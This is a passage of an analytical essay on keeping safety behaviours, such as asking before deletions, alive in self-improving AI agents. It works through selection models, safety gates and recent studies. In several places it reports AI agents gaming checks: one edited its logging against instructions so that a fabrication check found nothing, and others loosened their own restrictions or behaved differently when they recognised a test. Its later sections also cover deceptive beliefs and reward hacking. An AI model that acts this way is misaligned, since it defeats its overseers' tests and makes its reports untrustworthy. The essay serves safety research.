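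The table shows the expected results for populations of 20 agents after 50 generations, if edits break the habit of asking 1% of the time and never restore it. Where asking affects an agent's score, it changes the score by five points, as in the earlier examples.

| Benchmark | Populations still asking, parents chosen by score | Populations still asking, parents chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Asking is neutral | 61% | 61% |
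| Asking is costly | Under 5% | 61% |
| Asking pays | About 96% | 61% |

Departures from these figures would point to different explanations. If asking declined faster under selection than under random choice on the neutral benchmark, the edits that raise scores would also be breaking the habit. If it declined faster on the costly benchmark than on the neutral one even when parents were chosen at random, the editing model would be removing the habit in response to the failed tasks it read about. If the loss were the same under selection and random choice on all three benchmarks, selection would have little effect on it.

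The effect of selection against a behaviour would be easy to detect, because about ten runs per arm could distinguish 5% from 61%. For a neutral behaviour, detecting a fall from 61% to 40% would take about 90 runs per arm, or 180,000 agents in total, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run produced 80. Researchers would need short tasks and an inexpensive model. They could also put several neutral safety behaviours into each agent to get more information from each run, although one edit might break more than one of them.

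For a model that retrains itself, shuffling the rewards among its answers is equivalent to choosing parents at random. Researchers would have to compare models whose weights had moved equally far from the original, since a larger change could itself cause more forgetting. If refusals fell as much with shuffled rewards as with real ones, changing the benchmark's rewards would not stop the loss unless the new rewards covered refusal.

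## How strongly and how often safety must be selected

In the earlier calculations, an agent that stopped asking before it deleted files had no fewer offspring as a result. Now suppose a safety test detects the agents that no longer ask, and failing it reduces their offspring by a fraction s, the selection strength. The reduction could come from points deducted on a benchmark, or from a person who rejects some of the unsafe versions. If a rule discards every version that fails the test, whatever its other scores, then s is 1 and the rule is a safety gate.

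### The maintenance condition

With a cost c and a breakage rate m, the agents that ask multiply by (1 − c)(1 − m) per generation, and those that don't multiply by 1 − s. If no edit restores the habit, it persists in a large population only if

$$(1-c)(1-m)>1-s$$

With c = 0.03 and m = 0.01, the left side is 0.9603, so s must exceed about 0.04. For small values the threshold is close to c + m, because the test has to make up for both the cost and the breakage. With a weaker test the habit still disappears, only more slowly. With a stronger one, the share of agents that ask settles at the point where they multiply exactly as fast as the population as a whole:

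$$\hat p=1-\frac{m(1-c)}{s-c}$$

| Selection strength s | Long-run share that ask |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3% |
| 0.06 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 86% |
| 0.20 | 94% |
| 0.50 | 98% |
| 1 (safety gate) | 99% |

The share rises steeply just above the threshold and then levels off. A perfect gate does only slightly better than a test that discards a random half of the agents that don't ask. (The last 1% are newly edited agents that the gate has not yet tested.) But the half must be random. If the test always exposes some ways of breaking the habit and never exposes others, s is zero for agents broken in the unexposed ways, and they will take over as if there were no test.

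A behaviour that raises the score doesn't need a safety test to persist, because its c is negative. The policy check in the earlier example raised an agent's selection weight by 14%, and with s = 0 the formula gives it a long-run share of 92%.

A designer can get a similar effect by tying safety to a skill that the benchmark already rewards. Suppose one task in ten involves a deletion, and an unapproved deletion fails the task. For an agent that solves half its tasks, deleting without asking lowers its score by five points and its selection weight by 24%, as before. With c = 0.03, about 95% of agents would keep the habit of asking. This takes little extra computation beyond a simulated user to answer the agent's questions, though someone has to write the tasks.

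All of this assumes a large population. In a small one, the net advantage, s − c, must also exceed the drift limit. With an effective size of 20, that limit is 5%, so an s of 0.06 would meet the maintenance condition but have almost no effect, because the net advantage would be only 3%.

### Testing every few generations

Safety tests cost money, so a developer may not want to run them on every generation. If the tests come every k generations, breakage and cost act k times for each time that the test does, and the condition becomes

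$$\left[(1-c)(1-m)\right]^k>1-s$$

| Generations between tests | Minimum s, 3% cost | Minimum s, no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Rare tests can therefore preserve a safety behaviour, but only if the penalty for failing them is severe. Deducting a few marks every tenth generation would not preserve a behaviour that puts agents at a 3% disadvantage.

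Spreading a fixed number of tests evenly across generations works less well than running them all at once. Suppose a developer can test, on average, a tenth of the population per generation and discards every agent that fails. If the developer tests a random tenth each generation, s is effectively 0.10 and 86% of agents ask in the long run. If the developer tests everyone every tenth generation, the share falls from 99% just after a test to 89% just before the next one. Random sampling does worse because some broken lineages go untested for much longer than ten generations and keep multiplying.

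In an infinite population, a perfect gate maintains a behaviour however long the interval between tests, because a few agents always still have it. In a real, finite population, the last agents with the behaviour can disappear between tests, and the gate can't restore a behaviour that no agent has.

### What biologists found about rare use

*The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, whose formula for the time to loss appeared earlier, deals with exactly this danger. In the model, an event that kills every individual without the trait strikes at random, at an average rate of θ per generation. Let τ be the expected time until the population would lose the trait if no event ever came. The population then keeps the trait for an average of at least 100 million generations, provided that

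$$\tau>\frac{18}{\theta}$$

The result assumes a constant population size N, more than one new broken version per generation on average (mN > 1), and events that are not too rare for the population size (Nθ much greater than 1).

The random timing of events probably explains much of why the number 18 is so high. A population that has to last 100 million generations must survive even very unlucky gaps between events. The chance that a gap exceeds τ generations is e^(−θτ), which is about one in 66 million when θτ is 18.

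With m = 0.01 and c = 0.03, the main term for τ is 40 generations, so the events would have to occur roughly every two generations. With m = 0.001 and no cost, τ is about 1,000 generations, and one event every 56 generations is enough. These intervals are somewhat too short, because τ also grows slowly with population size.

A developer can use longer intervals between tests, since no self-improvement run lasts 100 million generations and scheduled tests don't leave long gaps by chance. But the interval should be well below τ, because τ is an average and many populations would lose the behaviour sooner. The assumption about population size is also a problem, because with m = 0.01 it requires more than 100 agents, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine produced in its whole run.

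Masel and colleagues found that the requirement drops to τ > 1.3/θ, whatever the value of mN, if the population is divided into several linked groups. For a τ of 40, that means one event in about 31 generations instead of one in two. Presumably a group that still has the trait can replace one that has lost it. A developer could likewise run several populations of agents and occasionally exchange versions between them, though each population would get less computing power and so improve more slowly.

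A simulation of parasitic wasps that make fat only in lean hosts gives more reason to hope that a rarely used trait can last. In *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021) tested how long the switch that controls fat production would last if hosts were nearly always fat. They gave 10,000 simulated individuals a perfectly working switch made of three numbers, each with a 0.1% chance per generation of changing slightly. The population then lived in a fat-rich environment for a million generations. In some runs, conditions that made the switch useful returned occasionally, for three generations at a time.

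When the switch was never used again, its performance fell to 50% correct decisions, no better than chance. Performance recovered to over 90% when the switch was used about every 100 generations, and to over 75% when it was used about every 1,000.

In both cases performance first dropped quickly, and the recovery to 90% took about 100,000 generations. Performance recovered because the three numbers grew larger, so a mutation of the usual size mattered less. An agent lineage of a hundred generations would experience the drop but not the recovery. Visser and colleagues also assumed that maintaining the switch does not reduce fitness, and they acknowledge that selection would work against the switch if it did.

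In the first of the two models, a mutation removes the trait outright. In the second, a mutation shifts a setting slightly, so a damaged switch still works some of the time and selection can repair it when the need returns. An approval step in an agent's code is closer to the first case, while a tendency to refuse that is spread over a model's weights may be closer to the second.

Slower adaptation between tests might also help preserve safety behaviours. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, propose that traits useful only in the long run can evolve because short-term selection is inefficient. A population that adapts quickly evolves towards whatever is best at the moment. But agents that adapted more slowly would also improve more slowly on the benchmark.

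### A gate or a weighted score

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends building security checks into the selection of candidates, as evolutionary optimisation does with constraints. A designer can use a gate, which removes unsafe candidates before ranking the rest, or a weighted score, which combines safety with the other criteria.

A small weight on safety in the score can be enough to maintain it. Suppose asking counts for 2% of the score in the Darwin Gödel Machine and ordinary tasks, half of which the agent solves, count for the rest. An agent that asks scores 51% and one that doesn't scores 49%, so the agent that doesn't ask becomes a parent about 10% less often. With this s of 0.10, 86% of a large population would retain a behaviour that otherwise carries a 3% disadvantage.

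But with a weighted score, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the loss of a safety behaviour. An edit that removes the question and raises the task score by a little over two points would increase the agent's total score. In the earlier example where nobody replies, asking lowers the task score by five points, so it would have to count for nearly 5% of the total score to offset that loss. A designer who sets the weight at the start has to guess the largest gain that any later edit could make by dropping the behaviour. A gate rejects such an edit however much it raises the task score.

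A gate has a different weakness, because it doesn't reward a version for becoming safer once that version clears the threshold. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules for a coding agent's scaffold, giving each rule the same starting scaffold and token budget. It used 30 tasks to measure how often the agent's code worked and how often it resisted a known attack. A hard safety threshold raised the security score only from 56.7% to 60.0%, the same as selecting for working code alone, while a weighted sum of the two scores raised it to 73.3%.

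Their own rule raised security to 93.3% and also produced the most working code. It judges a version mainly by its worst shortfall:

$$\max_j\;\lambda_j\,(z_j-f_j)$$

Here f_j is the version's score on objective j, z_j is the best score any version has reached on it, and λ_j is the objective's weight. Lower values of the expression are better. Suppose the best scores so far are 95% for working code and 95% for security, with equal weights. A version that scores 95% for working code and 60% for security has a higher average than one that scores 75% on both, but it ranks lower because its largest shortfall is 35 points instead of 20. A gain in one objective can't make up for a large deficit in the other. The system kept several versions, each the best for a different set of weights. With only 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

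A gate therefore suits a behaviour the agent already has, and a score suits one that still needs to improve. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, combined them the other way round, with a gate for usefulness and a score for safety. They evolved scaffolds to resist malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and documents. A version could become a parent only if it stayed about as useful as the original, and the system chose among those with the best trade-offs. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 45.0% to 46.7%.

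The gate for usefulness stops the search from improving safety by making the agent do nothing. One hand-designed defence in the same comparison blocked every attack but completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks. A trade-off between safety and usefulness still appeared on a second benchmark with a different model, where successful attacks fell from 82.6% to 62.0% and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

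Papers on other systems that select for both report similar results. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) kept an edit only if it passed a rule covering safety and usefulness. Successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the agent's average utility score rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. On a benchmark not used for selection, a score for harmful behaviour fell from 19.8% to 9.8%. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentBreeder, a system in which selecting for capability and safety together worked better than selecting for a single objective.

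These results show that selection can strengthen a safety behaviour without much loss of capability, at least when the starting scaffold leaves room to improve both.

### What a gate costs

The extra computation can be modest. If each new agent attempts 60 benchmark tasks, adding ten deletion tasks of similar length increases computation by about a sixth. Running them only in every tenth generation increases it by less than 2% on average.

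The larger drawback of a strict gate is usually that it wrongly rejects improvements. An agent that asks before 95% of deletions has only a 60% chance of asking in all ten tests, so a gate that requires a perfect result would discard many agents that are nearly as safe as their parents. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) measured a similar trade-off for updates that make an agent perform worse. Safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that the agents adopted, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards did not make the judgements more accurate, and the validation behind them agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time.

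### Safeguards that cover for one another

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested acceptance rules directly in 411 self-improvement runs. Most were controlled experiments in which each generation proposed deleting one of four written safeguards, and a rule determined whether the deletion was kept. In one setting, an agent cleared old entries from a simulated computer service, and one safeguard required it to ask the owner before deleting anything.

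This comes close to the benchmark in the missing experiment described earlier, where safety behaviour lowers the score, although the researchers planted the deletions instead of waiting for edits to cause them. They made asking lower task success by leaving some questions unanswered. The acceptance rule kept a change only if it improved task success by a statistically significant amount. When asking lowered task success by up to 8 percentage points, at most one run in six lost its protection. All six lost it at 15 points, and four did at 32 points.

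Measuring task success more precisely made runs more likely to lose their protection. When the safeguard lowered task success by 15 points, all six runs stayed protected if the rule compared versions on 20 tasks, and all six lost protection if it used 40. With more tasks, the rule could detect smaller gains, including the one from deleting the safeguard. A developer who makes the capability test more precise should therefore make the safety test stronger too.

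In a second setting, the agent had notes containing login details for several people and had to avoid using the wrong person's. The safeguards overlapped, so deleting one usually caused no visible harm while another still worked. The table compares rules, with six runs for each, and its last column shows how often the final agent misused login details after being switched to a weaker model.

| A change stays if the new version... | Extra safety tests | Runs that lost protection | Misuse with a weaker model |
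|---|---|---|---|
| solves more tasks | None | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| also causes no new harm in the same batch | 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| also passes a large safety test | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| solves more tasks and stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| solves significantly more tasks | None | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The large safety test prevented immediate harm but let the backup safeguards disappear, because an agent with one working safeguard passes as easily as an agent with four. The weaker model then failed because it relied on backups that the original model hadn't needed. Testing the agent with each safeguard removed in turn selects for the backups again, because each one then affects the result.

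The rule in the bottom row, which demands significant improvement, rejects nearly everything. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in only 8% of cases, compared with 96% for the rule in the top row. It also protected these safeguards only because they barely hindered the agent. Testing with each safeguard removed still worked where safeguards hindered the agent much more, but there it kept three of them and lowered success on harmless tasks by 35 points.

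### Making rare situations common

To test a conditional behaviour, developers have to create the situation that calls for it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends running the old and new versions on a fixed set of probes before adopting an update. It recommends restricting the new version, quarantining it or sending it for review if it is as useful as the old one but skips a required confirmation or refuses less. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose developers re-ran the original safety checks at every release as the system gained new abilities.

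A fixed set of tests can stop being informative once every version passes it. Wang and colleagues therefore used a second search to generate new attacks against versions that were already safe and useful. The search kept only attacks that succeeded while the agent still completed the user's task. Of 82 such attacks, 43 also succeeded against all four other scaffolds tested, so most of the weaknesses weren't specific to one version.

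Using these attacks in selection produced more very safe scaffolds than making the same number of further edits without them. The two searches found almost the same number of sufficiently useful scaffolds, 37 and 38. Finding the attacks required a separate search, with its own model calls and test runs.

### Code that the agent cannot edit

If no edit can remove a behaviour, m is zero and every agent keeps it without any safety test, however much it costs.

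In four runs where a model rewrote the scaffold's text freely, So and colleagues restored the safety text after every edit. All four final agents were safe, and they solved more harmless tasks than the agents from the other free-rewriting runs. In the simulated service, protecting only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six runs safe. It lowered success on harmless tasks by 5 points, compared with 35 points for testing with each safeguard removed. But the designer must know which text matters. In one run the agent added a tip, outside the protected text, that discouraged extra account checks.

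Safety limits work better when the program that carries out an action enforces them than when the model is only instructed to follow them. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) found that a leading model loosened its own restrictions in 25 of 72 requests when nothing stopped it. A check at the point of writing blocked every such change in 167 cases and still let agents alter permitted settings. The check covered only one tool, so an agent with shell access could have bypassed it.

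A guard must also cover the route by which an agent improves itself. In an agent framework that Lin and colleagues examined, the built-in security scanner blocked only 1 of 40 attacks that came in through the agent's own updates. The guard must cover the selection rule too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is "another object of optimization".

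All of these arrangements rely on people to choose the tests or the protected parts. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it is still an open question whether a self-improving system could preserve a safety property without any human input.

### Returning to a stored ancestor

A system can recover a lost behaviour from an archive, but only if it picks the right version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them use fewer resources. A typical edit made the program store the answer to a permission check and reuse it. This passed every test until the researchers changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission without the program detecting it.

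The researchers built their archives with parts of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its high score under the old rules, even though the archive contained a correct alternative. When the researchers updated the stored scores, the system chose correct programs in all 48 runs on the same tests. Checking programs for safety only when they enter an archive is therefore not enough if the requirements can change later.

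A second failure occurred without any change in the rules. Many systems keep the current version when they reject all the proposed replacements, even if the current version has also failed the safety test. In each of 14 such cases, keeping the current version left the system unsafe, and going back to the original program made it safe.

The version the system edits next also matters. Six generations of further repairs to the same 42 failed programs left 14 unsafe. When the model edited the original program instead, only one run was still unsafe. Repairing a failed program seems to work less well than editing the original, though the size of the difference depended on which model did the editing.

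Returning to the original version discards every improvement made since. Zhang and colleagues instead returned to a later version that passed the current tests, or paused if none did. In their main experiment, the final programs were correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests. In the experiment with changed rules, rechecking programs before use required 23% more tests.

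The check is necessary even for an ancestor that passed all the old tests. In 20 of 72 runs, the latest version that had passed them was unsafe after the rules changed. Updated tests also have gaps. When the researchers tried new combinations of events on the 48 runs with updated scores, 3 of the chosen programs still acted without permission.

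## When selection preserves passing the test and not the behaviour

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying computer programs. He wanted to see how the programs coped with a high mutation rate, and he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster because that would have hidden the effect. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first and then began to rise.

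The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so the test found no fast mutants to delete. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Certain tasks earned the programs extra speed, and the programs evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent as the programs ran, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

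He ran his original test on every mutant, and it was as strict as a safety gate, so it easily met the maintenance condition for slow copying. But it maintained slow copying only during the test. A safety test for self-improving agents could likewise maintain a behaviour that agents show only when tested.

### Losing a behaviour that still passes

In the simplest case, agents can keep passing a test while losing the behaviour elsewhere, without being able to detect the test. Suppose an agent has separate code for asking before deletions and asking before payments, and a safety gate tests only deletions. If edits break each piece of code 1% of the time and asking does not put an agent at a disadvantage, about 99% of agents still ask before deletions after 100 generations, but only 37% still ask before payments. The damage stays hidden until an agent has to make a payment, because only then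 should it ask.

Selection can also work against the behaviour outside the test. Suppose a developer tests every version for safety, then keeps the versions that work best for real users, who don't always reply to questions. Asking in real use has a cost c, and the safety test has a selection strength s. Now an edit produces a version that asks only when a task looks like a test. It correctly identifies a share d of the test tasks, and mistakes a share q of real tasks for tests. If each version faces one test task, and c and s(1 − d) are small, selection favours this version over one that always asks when

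$$c\,(1-q)>s\,(1-d)$$

The left side is what the version gains by not asking in real use, and the right side is what it loses by failing the tests it doesn't identify. With c = 0.03 and q = 0.1, it has to identify more than 73% of tests if s is 0.1, and more than 97% if the test is a safety gate. A severe penalty makes test-specific behaviour harder to evolve, because failing to identify one test can remove the version.

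If asking has no disadvantage, a version that recognises every test and asks only then is as likely to be selected as one that always asks. Edits that confine asking to tests then accumulate like any other damage that doesn't affect selection.

### An agent that got round the check

An agent can also get a perfect score by changing what the test records. The side experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* concerned a fault in the underlying language model. When its prompt was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it wrote that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

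The researchers ran the system for 150 iterations and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided inventing tool use in three programming tasks. An automatic check searched the agent's logs for signs of it. One agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had changed how the logs recorded tool use, despite an instruction not to, so the check found nothing even though the model could still invent results.

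Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its lineage first improved the logging, then tried various ways to deal with the fault, such as removing invented output from the text. Selection by score would still favour the agent that gamed the check.

While the agents modified themselves, the researchers had hidden the check's code from them. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see its code. Hiding the code therefore seems to help, but an agent that reads its own logs can still make a change that happens to defeat the check.

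### When deception pays

Harris used his tree of programs to work out what happens when people decide which programs reproduce and a program can gain by misleading them. Each program has some level of genuine capability and some strategy for deceiving its evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

Capability and deception, the two parts of fitness, evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Harris proved that if fitness has an upper limit and programs can produce locked copies, the average of each part converges to its highest reachable value. By the earlier theorem, average fitness converges to the highest reachable total. Any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, so that total is the sum of the two maxima. Average fitness can approach this sum only if the average of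 each part approaches its maximum.

Even a small reward for deception is enough for deceptive programs to outcompete honest ones. Suppose the most capable programs have a fitness of 10 and deception adds 1. If equal numbers of locked honest and deceptive copies start reproducing together, the deceptive ones outnumber the honest ones by about 117 to 1 after 50 generations. The deceptive copies are also as capable as they could be, so good performance is no evidence of honesty.

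The assumption that deception is always an advantage matters more than the exact formula. If evaluators often caught deceptive programs and removed them, f_D could become negative and selection would favour honesty. Harris's model leaves out people who learn from what the programs do.

Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement, so that a program gains nothing by deceiving a person. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria. The cases above support this, since Ofria's test and the check for invented tool use were both automatic. Lehman and colleagues describe another example, GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by automatic tests. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the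 tests counted as correctly sorted.

Another problem with the remedy is that many safety behaviours have no objective score. Code can check whether an agent asked before deleting a file, but it can't easily determine whether the question described the deletion honestly, whether a refused request was really harmful, or whether an error report left out the most important error. If a developer stops selecting for these behaviours because scoring them requires judgement, they start to decay. The remedy therefore works better for capabilities than for safety behaviours. For behaviours that need judgement, a developer could instead compare a random sample of the agents' reports with records of what the agents did, which would make deceiving the evaluator more likely to be penalised.

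### Harmful beliefs that score well

A test can spread harmful traits even if no agent detects the test or tries to deceive anyone. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of AI models under repeated alignment testing. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a signal, its effect on the test score, and a value, its real effect on the world. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, but the value of a belief has no direct effect on reproduction. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

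The correlation ρ between signal and value describes how good the test is. If both numbers follow normal distributions centred on zero, the share of all possible beliefs that are deceptive is

$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The share of all beliefs that help on the test but are harmful is 25% when the correlation ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Half of all beliefs help on the test, so about one in five of those is harmful even when ρ is 0.8.

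In the simplest simulations, each model's descendants were exact copies. With ρ = 0, the average share of deceptive beliefs reached about 35%, and with ρ = 1 it fell to zero. At ρ = 0.8, some deceptive beliefs still spread to whole populations, and the number varied between runs. Eicher attributes much of the outcome in these simulations to chance and to the population's starting beliefs. A harmful belief can also spread by hitchhiking with good ones.

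The final test scores averaged between about 0.39 and 0.43 regardless of the correlation, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have distinguished a population with no deceptive beliefs from one where a third of the beliefs were deceptive.

Eicher then used a more realistic mixture of beliefs and let random mutations replace some of them. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models' average value to the world fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

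In the last set of simulations, Eicher tried several changes separately and then together. Gradually improving the evaluators, so that the correlation rose over time, lowered the final share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised the average value, while test scores stayed about the same.

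Mutation probably helped by supplying alternatives to the deceptive beliefs that selection removes. But Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so two of them might have been enough. The beliefs in the model also act independently, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size. Replacing the questions may not help a developer unless the new ones measure real behaviour better.

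### Do language models act differently in tests?

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

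Those figures allow a rough estimate from the formula above. If a model's ratings of tests and of real tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, a model with a score of 0.89 could identify 89% of tests while mistaking 30% of real tasks for tests. With c = 0.03 and s = 0.1, a version that used this ability would need to identify only 79% of tests to gain an advantage, so it would have one. Under a safety gate, it would need to identify about 98%, so it would lose.

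But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never do so unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and co-workers finding that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model less likely to mention being tested and more likely to misbehave. Ram Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer models with downloadable weights mention being tested more often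 and that this inflates their measured safety. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), a model that detects a test may instead comply more readily with harmful requests, because nothing real seems to be at stake.

*A Calibrated Instrument* also cites contrary evidence from Knecht and co-workers, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. What a model says may be a poor guide to what it has detected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models and could tell tests from real conversations by each model's internal state. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it.

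A difference in behaviour can also survive when the model stops mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this difference in deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such differences arise naturally.

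*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that the internal signals that supposedly represent a test mostly respond to the structured format that benchmarks use. This weakens the claim that models have a concept of being tested, but test-specific behaviour doesn't require one. Ofria's programs responded only to particular numbers. If an agent asked for approval only when a prompt had the format of a benchmark, it would pass the test and might still delete a user's files without asking.

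None of these experiments followed agents through generations of self-modification under a safety test. They show that language models can behave differently in tests, but no one has measured how quickly selection would spread such behaviour.

### Making the test harder to separate from the behaviour

A broader test can preserve the general behaviour if no simpler rule passes it. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated agents that had to learn during their lives which foods were poisonous. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so evolution produced agents that alternated between eating and not eating, whatever was in front of them. Randomising the order solved the problem, because an agent could then score well only by learning which foods were safe.

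Variety seems to help with language models too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes a study in which a model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of Anthropic's programming tasks and then also attempted sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More diverse safety training was effective. A reader of the study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, notes that adding agent tasks to the training removed the misbehaviour, but that these tasks resembled the ones in the final test. The result is encouraging, but success on unfamiliar tasks would be stronger evidence of general good behaviour.

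A varied test of whether the agent asks before deleting would include different tools, prompt formats and kinds of file, along with other actions the agent can't undo. It would also need enough tasks to catch occasional lapses, because an agent that fails to ask before 1% of deletions passes a ten-task test about 90% of the time.

Even a varied test needs renewing, because agents can evolve to exploit whatever it leaves out. GenProg's developers repeatedly closed the loopholes its programs found, by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour, and eventually got working repairs. Eicher's result suggests checking each new set of tasks against how agents behave in real use before using it for selection.

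Tasks sampled from real use are the hardest for an agent to treat differently from ordinary work, and a developer may not need many of them. Suppose a random tenth of versions in each generation face a real-use task they can't distinguish from ordinary work, and the developer discards those that fail. If asking carries a 3% selection disadvantage and edits make agents ask only in tests 1% of the time, 86% of agents still ask in real use in the long run, the same share as in the earlier example of testing a random tenth.

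But such tasks are hard to construct. Li and colleagues found that real conversations carry traces of the model that took part in them, and that these traces affect how much the conversations look like tests to other models. The traces remained even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, so a developer would do best to sample recent work from the agent's own lineage.

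The developer can also measure the gap between tests and real use by recording how often an agent asks before deleting something in each setting. If it asks 99% of the time in tests and 90% in real use, about 100 deletions in each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could then select agents on their behaviour in real use, as Ofria eventually did with his programs.
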